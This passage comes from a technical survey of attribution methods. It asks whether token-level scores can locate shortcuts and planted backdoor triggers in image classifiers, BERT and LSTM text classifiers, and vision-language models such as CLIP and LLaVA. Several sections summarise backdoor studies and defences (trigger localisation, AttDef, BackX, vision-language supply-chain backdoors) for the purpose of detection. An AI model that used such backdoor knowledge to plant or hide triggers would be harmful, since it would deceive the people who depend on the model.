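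This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. Training the classifier required 70 models known to have the shortcut, and anyone who can build such models already knows the cue. The classifier also takes the whole map as input, so it could succeed by detecting a faint pattern spread across the image. A threshold applied to one token at a time can't detect such a pattern, and correctly classifying a model as spurious doesn't locate the cue.

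### How much credit goes to the planted feature?

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total score that falls within the region $F$ where the planted mark can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Researchers trained 100 image classifiers using five types of mark: a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the models reached 95% accuracy. Because almost all of that accuracy comes from the mark, nearly 100% of the attribution score should fall within the mark's region. The best method was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction when different combinations of parts are present. On average, it put 69% of the score in a region that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that an evenly spread score would put there.

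The maps also changed little as the models came to rely more on the mark. During training, the share of the score in the marked region rose consistently with accuracy only when SHAP was applied to models that used a watermark. No method was reliably better at finding faint marks, which people are most likely to miss without help.

A model can also use the absence of a mark. If only positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for a negative label. The maps were often worse at showing this absence than at showing the watermark itself. To show it, a token-selection method would have to pick a patch that looks ordinary.

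Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights in a text classifier built on a recurrent network. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The models were more than 97% accurate, so they must have been using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model, by planting a known cue in a similar model and checking that the method finds it.

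Backdoor triggers allow a simpler version of this test. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods on 100 images per model. They drew a box around the area each method highlighted and divided the box's overlap with the trigger by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. They also replaced the pixels in the box with those from the clean image and counted how often the model returned to the correct answer.

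The results depended on the network. With plain gradients on VGG-16, a square trigger in the corner became harder to find as it grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide. The overlap fell from 0.54 to 0.27 and the share of corrected answers from 73% to 24%, because the attribution map traced only the edges of larger triggers. On AlexNet, with triggers in random positions, the same increase in size raised the overlap from 0.57 to 0.74 and the share of corrected answers from 88% to 98%.

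A method can also remove a trigger without locating it precisely. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer, corrected every answer for a small corner trigger on ResNet-50, but the overlap was only 0.16. If a box with that overlap contains the whole trigger, it is about six times as large as the trigger, so unlearning that selected everything in the box would mostly train on harmless content. LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output, corrected the most answers on 14 of the 18 models with several triggers, but its overlap was often lower than that of other methods.

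Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that this earlier test doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changes the answer. Their benchmark, BackX, includes both visible and invisible triggers. It measures what share of the trigger falls among the pixels with the highest attribution scores, and whether restoring those pixels lowers the model's score for the attacker's target and raises it for the correct class. They also found that ignoring the signs of the attribution scores can considerably change which areas are highlighted, so a result for one version of a method may not apply to another.

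### Planted words in text classifiers

The strongest positive result comes from text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another inserted word is present, and in the third, the order of two words determines the label. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the word alone would not predict the label.

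They trained a transformer (BERT) and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) on the original data plus 20% altered examples. On texts where only the planted words determined the label, both types of model were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained without the altered examples were right half the time, as expected from guessing. This confirms that the models trained with altered examples had learned the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

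If a shortcut consists of $k$ words, precision is the average share of those words among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts and $G(x)$ contains the planted words in text $x$. The table gives the mean precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, followed by the lowest and highest values. The integrated gradients results use the best baseline for each model, and the LIME results use 3,000 altered copies of each text.

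| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| LIME | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |

Gradient length located the planted words almost perfectly for BERT but was mediocre for the LSTM, where gradient times input did much better. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. For the LSTM, gradient times input found a single planted word in every film review in the IMDB dataset, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut worked only if two words appeared together.

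On the two-word shortcuts, the length of the LSTM's gradient had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56. A method that always finds only one of the two words would score 0.50. An unlearning method that uses these attributions could therefore train on only half of the shortcut.

Small implementation choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For single words in IMDB reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline and 0.28 with its padding token. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

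These results come from one training run per model. The precision measure also assumes that the user knows how many words to select, but in practice a threshold on the scores has to determine that number. The first step of Chefer and colleagues' rule resembles gradient times input but works on the messages between tokens, so the poor results for BERT don't necessarily apply to it.

### Masking words with high scores

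AttDef, a defence for text classifiers introduced in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), selects tokens by their attribution scores, much as UBT does. It scores words with a form of relevance propagation and masks those above a threshold before the model classifies the text. If the defender has the poisoned training data, AttDef also uses the scores to compile a list of suspected trigger words and masks them wherever they occur. The table shows the results for this case with BERT, averaged over four attacks. Precision is the share of detected words that are triggers, and recall is the share of triggers detected.

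| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Fall in attack success (points) | Fall in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 64.6 | 2.1 |
| OLID (tweets) | 0.32 | 0.77 | 71.1 | 1.2 |
| AG News (news) | 0.09 | 0.85 | 98.4 | 3.4 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.04 | 0.65 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.65 | 80.0 | 2.9 |

On average, AttDef found about two-thirds of the triggers, but roughly five of every six words it flagged were harmless. Masking harmless words does limited damage because the classifier can usually rely on the rest of the text. Making the model unlearn the flagged words would be riskier because it would change how the model treats them in every future text.

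AttDef can work even when its detection fails. For one attack on IMDB, detection precision and recall were both zero, yet attack success fell by 90.7 percentage points. This may be because AttDef also scores and masks words in each new text. As with CleanSight, stopping an attack is weak evidence that a method has correctly identified the trigger.

Li and colleagues choose the threshold with a small set of clean texts. They start at 0.99 and lower it until accuracy on those texts has fallen by 2 percentage points. This limits the loss of accuracy, but the method then masks words even when the model has no backdoor. On such models, accuracy on clean test data fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

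Without the training data, AttDef reduced attack success by only 48.3 points on average. On the tweets, the reduction was 24.4 points with three inserted trigger words and 60.7 points with one. Li and colleagues suggest that several triggers split the attribution, so each scores lower, but they think the main cause is more likely to be unreliable scores for rare words. Against an attack that replaces ordinary words with natural-sounding alternatives, AttDef lowered a success rate of 92.3% by only 2.7 points.

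### Recent tests and vision-language models

Newer studies of text-only language models still assume that triggers have high scores. *Patcher* (2026) describes a defence that measures how sensitive the model's response is to each token, then uses clustering to separate likely triggers from other words. This avoids a manual threshold, but a saturated trigger can still have a small gradient. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on the trigger when it was the word "cf". But when the trigger was the length of the text, the high scores went to words around and after the point where the text became long enough, although no particular word was the cue.

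Few direct tests exist for CLIP and generative vision-language models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) comes closest. It reports that attribution combined with an analysis of the model's internal activations ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases on Qwen3-VL. However, the scores explained the output of a separate backdoor detector, not the model's answer. The trigger was also a word in the prompt ("image" or "images"), so the test doesn't show whether attribution can find a patch in a picture.

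Two other recent papers don't test whether attributions find planted cues. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) considers whether a generative model's attention, rather than its attribution scores, collapses onto a trigger. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) checks whether maps from 11 existing attribution methods on generative models match the relevant part of an X-ray, and finds that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients perform poorly.

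A direct test on CLIP would be fairly simple. Researchers could put the banana patch inside one of the 49 image tokens of a backdoored ViT-B/32 model and count how often that token gets the highest attribution score for "banana". They would also need to repeat the test on a clean CLIP model. If the patch ranked first there almost as often, its high score in the backdoored model would be weak evidence that the attribution had detected the backdoor.

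## Can a token score be checked when the shortcut is unknown?

Researchers knew which tokens should score highest in the planted-cue experiments, but they don't know this for a natural shortcut, so they compare the scores with the model's behaviour. The most common method is to remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two tests of this kind. The deletion test removes pixels or tokens from the highest score to the lowest and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores them in the same order. If $T_i$ is the set of the $i$ highest-scoring tokens out of $d$, and $f$ is the model's confidence, the areas under the two curves are

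$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ without } T_i),\qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with only } T_i)$$

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Suppose an image has four tokens, one of which is the banana patch, and the model's confidence in "banana" is 0.9 with the patch and 0.1 without it. Ranking the patch first gives a deletion area of 0.1, and ranking it last gives 0.7. For generative models, Yuan and colleagues measure confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the original response's tokens.

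Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on human expectations. If a model recognises a car by the road under it, an accurate map highlights the road. That map would do well on the deletion test but poorly when compared with a box drawn around the car.

The deletion test would also count a map that highlights the car as a success if the model used the car. A low deletion area shows that the top-ranked tokens matter to this output, but not whether they are a valid reason for the answer. It also doesn't show that unlearning should target those tokens, because they may carry useful information too.

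A ranking with the highest possible insertion area can still put the wrong tokens at the top. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce scores that maximise this area directly. They show that the best ranking also gives the best selection of every size, provided that the best set of $n$ tokens is always contained in the best set of $n+1$. This condition can fail when tokens affect the output only in combination. Suppose a food bowl alone gives a confidence of 0.3 in "banana", either half of a two-part trigger alone gives 0, and both halves together give 0.9. The best single token is the bowl and the best pair is the trigger, so no ranking gives the best selection at both sizes.

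### What replaces a removed token?

Most image models need a complete image, so researchers must replace the pixels they remove. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. They avoided a constant background for insertion because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might lead the model to classify it as a balloon. They found blurring too weak for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

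Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the side effects of blacking out image patches in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

Blacking out parts of an image can bias a model's predictions, which can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that LIME ranked highest for a ResNet, those it ranked highest for other models, and random regions. All three changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast. They then repeated the test on a vision transformer, which can process an image with some of its tokens missing. When they dropped tokens instead of blacking them out, removing the regions LIME ranked highest for that model changed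 its predictions fastest, while removing random regions had little effect. Training a ResNet on images with missing patches also reduced the bias, but it produces a different model from the one under investigation.

Transformer versions of CLIP can drop tokens in the same way, but the ResNet-50 version in the banana experiment cannot. In a generative model, dropping tokens works less well after the encoder has mixed information between them.

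The replacement also affects which attribution method appears to be best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, using replacements such as black pixels, average colours, noise and shuffled parts of the image. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. Their insertion ranking was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike the model's normal inputs. With most replacements, the model made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole image.

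Picard and colleagues show that even in a linear model, which input matters more depends on how the inputs are changed. For $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=1$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_1$ matters more under this test. But adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the output three times as much for $x_2$ as for $x_1$. Gradient times input is optimal when inputs are set to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added.

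Removing or restoring only the top-ranked image regions partly avoids the effects of large masks. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) concentrates on the top 10%, 20% and 30% of regions, before those effects dominate. This suits token selection, which usually concerns only the highest scores.

### Removing one token at a time

Deletion tests check scores from another method, but removal can also produce the scores. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this to search for unknown shortcuts. Their model, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 196 patch tokens. They run it once on the whole image and once without each token, and define the influence of token $k$ as

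$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$. This is called leave-one-out attribution. It needs 197 runs per image but no gradients or replacement pixels. It also captures an effect that the rule of Chefer and colleagues misses: if a token was drawing attention away from the others, they receive that attention once it is gone.

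Kang and colleagues then compare tokens inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object. If $B_{\text{in}}$ and $B_{\text{out}}$ are the two sets of tokens, with $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ members, the average and maximum token spuriosity indices are

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_i},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_i}{\max_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_i}$$

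Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a shortcut. M-TSI is more sensitive to a single influential token, such as part of a watermark.

They tested three versions of ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered more than 160 tokens. One version learned from labels. DINO and MAE first learned without labels, DINO by matching its outputs for different views of an image and MAE by reconstructing hidden patches. The table shows mean values for the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one misclassified.

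| Model | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, some wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on tokens outside the box, so training affects which tokens a model relies on even when the architecture is the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower values, which is true of M-TSI overall, but A-TSI was higher for these images in two of the three models. For the supervised model, their M-TSI was also higher when the box covered more than 80 tokens.

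The indices may also miss the causes of errors. Kang and colleagues define influence by the model's confidence in the correct class. If a background token pushes the model towards a wrong class, removing it makes the correct class more likely, so its influence is negative. M-TSI measures only the highest positive influence and would miss that token. Explaining the error would require measuring the model's confidence in the wrong class.

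Space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had the three highest M-TSI values among correctly classified images in all three models, ranging from 2.56 to 4.99. Kang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to see these small objects and use the surroundings instead. This is plausible, but M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects simply because more tokens lie outside the box than inside it. If a ball occupies one token and all 196 influences are random noise from the same distribution, the highest influence will be outside the box in 99.5% of images.

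Individual images give clearer examples. In some, influential tokens were on a watermark, and in sports pictures the models often used the people instead of the labelled object. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models to classify breast masses on mammograms, with the breast as the relevant region instead of an object box. In some images, the influential tokens were outside the breast, such as on fat tissue in the chest. These are selected examples, with no figures for how often this happened or whether it led to wrong diagnoses.

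All of these results depend on treating everything outside the box as irrelevant. For the class "rapeseed", one annotator's box covers a few plants and another's covers the whole field, so the same kind of plant can count as a shortcut in one image and as the object in the other. Conversely, a shortcut inside the box, such as a trigger patch on a dog's back or a surgical marker inside the breast, would lower both indices. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are only a proxy and that they haven't validated the indices against known shortcuts.

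An older approach adds noise to the object or to its surroundings. On 4,375 images, it agreed with the indices on whether the value was above 1 in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the model and index. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most images may have values below 1. If 75% of images had values below 1 under each approach, the two would agree 62.5% of the time even if their results were independent.

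### When either of two cues is enough

Single tokens usually had little influence. For the supervised model, masking the most influential token lowered its average confidence by 0.06, and masking the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. One likely reason is that images contain more evidence than the model needs, which is a serious problem for leave-one-out scores.

Suppose an image has two cues, $a$ and $b$, which equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the output is $\max(a,b)$. When both cues are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Both therefore get a leave-one-out score of zero, the same as an irrelevant patch, although removing both changes the output to 0.

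The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this case better. It adds the cues in every possible order and averages the contribution of each. If $a$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $b$ adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, the contributions are reversed, so each cue gets one half. For two cues, one can also compute the value from the drops in output after removal:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_a + D_{ab} - D_b)$$

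$D_a$ and $D_b$ are the drops after removing each cue alone, both 0 here, and $D_{ab}$ is the drop after removing both, 1 here. Yuan and colleagues use this formula to divide credit between the whole image and the whole text.

The Shapley value still doesn't show how the cues interact. The table compares the example with the product $ab$, which is zero unless both cues are present.

| Output | Drop after removing one cue | Drop after removing both | Shapley value of each cue |
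|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the model needs both cues, a repair that breaks its link with one will stop the shortcut, but if either cue is enough, the shortcut will still work through the other. The drops show which case applies, but the Shapley values don't.

Integrated gradients can be misleading here too. If $a$ is 1.01 and $b$ is 1, then $a$ is larger along the whole path from a baseline of zero. The method therefore assigns 1.01 to $a$ and zero to $b$, although $b$ alone would produce almost the same output. The Shapley values are 0.51 for $a$ and 0.50 for $b$.

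Deletion and insertion tests also disagree in this situation. Adding either cue to an empty image raises the output to 1, whereas deletion has no effect until both cues are gone. A large gap between the two results may therefore indicate redundancy.

Exact Shapley values for 196 tokens would require the output for $2^{196}$ combinations, so practical methods sample combinations instead. Kang and colleagues note that a leave-one-out score is only one term of the Shapley value, with a weight of 1/196. Removing every pair of tokens would take 19,110 runs per image and would reveal cues carried by two tokens, but not a signal spread over many. Backdoor signals can be that redundant. In the CleanSight experiments on LLaVA, randomly removing 90% of the image tokens barely affected the attack, so removing one token at a time would probably reveal nothing.

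Another option is to score groups of tokens together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this for models that learn the groups during training. It also proves that scores for separate features cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

### Randomising the model

Randomisation checks change the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an attribution map can't explain what a model has learned if the map stays the same when that learning is removed. In one check, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. In the other, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

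Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of absolute scores remained similar to the trained model's, but the ranking of signed scores lost almost all similarity as soon as the top layers were randomized.

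Failing such a check is a good reason for caution, but passing is weak evidence that a method can locate shortcuts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Plain gradients passed them, yet in the later hospital-tag experiments they highlighted the tag even in models that didn't rely on it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute the checks themselves in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that pure noise gets an excellent result because two noise maps have nothing in common. The check therefore favors noisy methods, including plain gradients.

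Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should not change completely. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights are, so the lake should score close to zero before and after randomisation. Randomisation changes networks with residual connections even less. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

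In one occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check. This doesn't establish which methods are better, because the occlusion test replaced regions with blurred copies, which may bias its results.

The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task and the measure of similarity. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results can depend on how researchers randomise the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits the image-similarity index SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. It instead uses rank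 correlation, on which noise would also do well, and a comparison of edge directions.

For token selection, the most useful measure is how many of the top tokens stay the same, because overall similarity can remain high when the top tokens change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into the vision transformer still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomisation, but only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth were the same, about what one would expect by chance.

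### When attribution is no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some questions about a model cannot be answered reliably from its attribution scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

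The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the others stay fixed, such as whether the output changes at all and whether it rises or falls. It requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside this range. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine that behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

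Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is a test's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is its worst-case chance of clearing a model that doesn't. A test with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity, which is no better than flagging 90% of models at random.

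The question concerns only values near the current one, but an integrated gradients score depends on a distant baseline. In a model with one feature, whose current value is 1 and baseline is 0, integrated gradients gives the feature a score of $f(1)-f(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises from 0 to 1 before the feature reaches 0.9 and then stays flat. Another model's output is 0 at 0, 0.5 at 0.9, 1 at 1 and 1.5 at 1.1. The feature scores 1 in both models, but moving it by 0.1 from its current value has no effect in the first model and changes the output by 0.5 in the second.

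The theorem doesn't apply to every use of attribution. Gradients can answer the question for sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods work for linear models. Leave-one-out scores and the rule of Chefer and colleagues don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but this doesn't make them reliable. The effect of removing a token is also a different question, because removal usually moves the token all the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients gives the exact effect of removal in the one-feature example, but it may not with several features, as the $\max(a,b)$ example shows.

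The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of small images. They used each method's scores to judge whether a feature had an unusually large effect on the output, and whether raising or lowering it would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, though, and a patch of hundreds of pixels may be easier to assess.

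Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model itself many times. To find out whether a feature affects the output, one can try random values within the range and see whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with a probability of at least

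$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. A single patch in ViT-B/32 has 3,072 colour values, so trying every kind of change is impossible.

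If a patch gets a high score for "banana", one can test whether it has the same effect in other images by pasting it into 100 other photographs and counting how often the model's answer changes to "banana". A score for the original image can't show this. But a real banana cut out of a photograph might also pass the test, so a person still has to decide whether the patch is a valid reason for the answer.

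## What distorts token scores in vision-language models?

A deletion test can show that a ranking of tokens is poor, but not why. In vision-language models, a token's score can depend on whether it is a word or an image patch, where it comes in the sequence, and what the model stores at its position. Most of the evidence on these distortions comes from ordinary images and questions, so their effect on finding shortcuts is partly inferred.

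### Text outranks images

When a generative model answers a question about a picture, attribution methods tend to assign most of the attribution to the text. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which a model correctly counts two dogs. Two existing methods, IFR and FlashTrace, rank no image patches among the ten highest-scoring tokens, many of which are option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE, the method developed by Yuan and colleagues, ranks seven patches in the top ten.

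A low score for an image can be correct, because a model can sometimes predict the answer from the question alone. VTRACE therefore measures how much each input matters by replacing the image, the question, or both with padding and recording how far the log-probability of the original response falls in each case. If these drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the Shapley formula for two inputs gives the image a value of $\phi_I=\tfrac12(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T)$, and swapping $I$ and $T$ gives the text's value, $\phi_T$.

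The image's share of the credit is $s=\phi_I/(\phi_I+\phi_T)$. VTRACE then multiplies the score $u_i$ of every image token by

$$\lambda=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}u_j}{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}u_i}$$

Suppose the log-probability falls by 20 without the image, 50 without the question and 60 without either. The Shapley values are 15 for the image and 45 for the question, so the image should get 25% of the credit. If the original scores add up to 2 for the image and 98 for the text, VTRACE multiplies the image scores by about 16 to give the image that share.

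This calibration changes how patches rank against words but leaves the ranking among patches unchanged. When Yuan and colleagues ranked patches and words together, it had a modest effect, raising the insertion score from 0.602 to 0.610 (higher is better) and lowering the deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187 (lower is better). The calibration also relies on the model's response to an input made entirely of padding, which is unlike the model's normal inputs.

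An earlier step in VTRACE subtracts the average image vector from each image token's value vector, and the average text vector from each text token's, so that a token's score reflects only how it differs from others of its type. Leaving out this step worsened the results by about as much as leaving out calibration. The subtraction probably helps when the trigger is a small patch. But if a whole-image trigger shifts all the image vectors in the same direction, the subtraction would remove much of the trigger's signal.

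### Evidence that reaches the answer indirectly

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an image patch can influence the answer through the words of that reasoning. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the decisive evidence is an officer's cap, which affects the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap's patch ranks 164th of 176 when only its direct contribution is counted. Following the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

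To add up the paths, VTRACE first estimates the direct contribution $W_{ij}$ of each token $i$ to each later token $j$. It does this by measuring how closely the information that $i$ passes on through attention matches the total update that attention makes to $j$. After dividing all entries by the largest, which gives $\widehat W$, it computes

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\gamma^3\widehat W^3+\cdots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

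The entries of $\widehat W^2$ cover paths with one intermediate token, the entries of $\widehat W^3$ cover paths with two, and so on. The sum has a finite number of terms because tokens contribute only to later tokens. The setting $\gamma$ controls the weight of longer paths, and its default value of 1 gives them no extra penalty.

Suppose the cap's direct contribution to the answer is 0.01. It contributes 0.3 to "wearing" and 0.4 to "badge", which contribute 0.2 and 0.5 to the answer, and "wearing" contributes 0.1 to "badge". The strongest path, through "badge", carries $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. All four paths together carry

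$$0.01+0.3\times0.2+0.4\times0.5+0.3\times0.1\times0.5=0.285$$

A token's final score, before calibration, is its total contribution to the answer multiplied by the sum of 1 and everything it receives from earlier tokens. Tokens that pass on a lot of information therefore get higher scores.

Missing indirect paths seem to explain much of the imbalance in credit between text and images. The image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer when only direct contributions were counted, and 8.5% when all paths were counted. The path sum was by far the most important part of VTRACE. Without it, the insertion score for the joint ranking fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273.

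Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows VTRACE's average improvement over the best other method on each benchmark.

| Tokens ranked | Higher insertion score | Lower deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches only | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Patches and words together | 7.1% | 18.0% |

VTRACE also did best in most tests on three other models, with a few narrow exceptions. On InternVL3.5-8B, for example, attention rollout had a better insertion score for image patches on one benchmark (0.622 against 0.617).

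Adding up paths can introduce its own bias, because early tokens have more routes to the answer. If every token contributed 0.01 to every later token, the last token before the answer would get a total of 0.01, while a token with 300 others in between would get about 0.2. Images usually come before the question, so some of their extra credit may be due to position. Position can't explain all of it, because the path sum also improved the ranking of patches among themselves, raising the insertion score from 0.578 to 0.631.

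None of these tests involved a known shortcut. Yuan and colleagues had no labels showing which tokens the model used, so they relied on deletion and insertion tests. They also told the models to reason step by step, which gave VTRACE many intermediate words to trace. In one of their examples, VTRACE did slightly worse than AttnLRP, and they suggest that VTRACE can miss image regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect.

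Shortcuts may often fall into this category. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues than explicit cues in the text. A backdoored model that describes a plane is unlikely to mention the trigger patch in the corner first. If the patch acts mostly on the word "plane" itself, there are few indirect paths to add up. VTRACE's path scores also don't use gradients, so they can't explain the difference between two possible answers, such as "banana" and "dog".

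### Position, padding and attention sinks

Raw attention favours image tokens near the end of the sequence. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention from text to each image token in LLaVA-1.5 over many images. The average rose sharply towards the last tokens, which represent the bottom of the picture. They attribute this to recency bias, the tendency of language models to favour recent tokens. Padding, the blank area that fills out an image to the required shape, also received too much attention.

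Their correction fits an exponential curve to the average attention at each position and divides every token's attention by it:

$$\hat a_i=\frac{a_i}{\mu e^{\sigma i/L}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention to the $i$-th of $L$ image tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the height and steepness of the curve. The correction then zeroes the attention to padding tokens.

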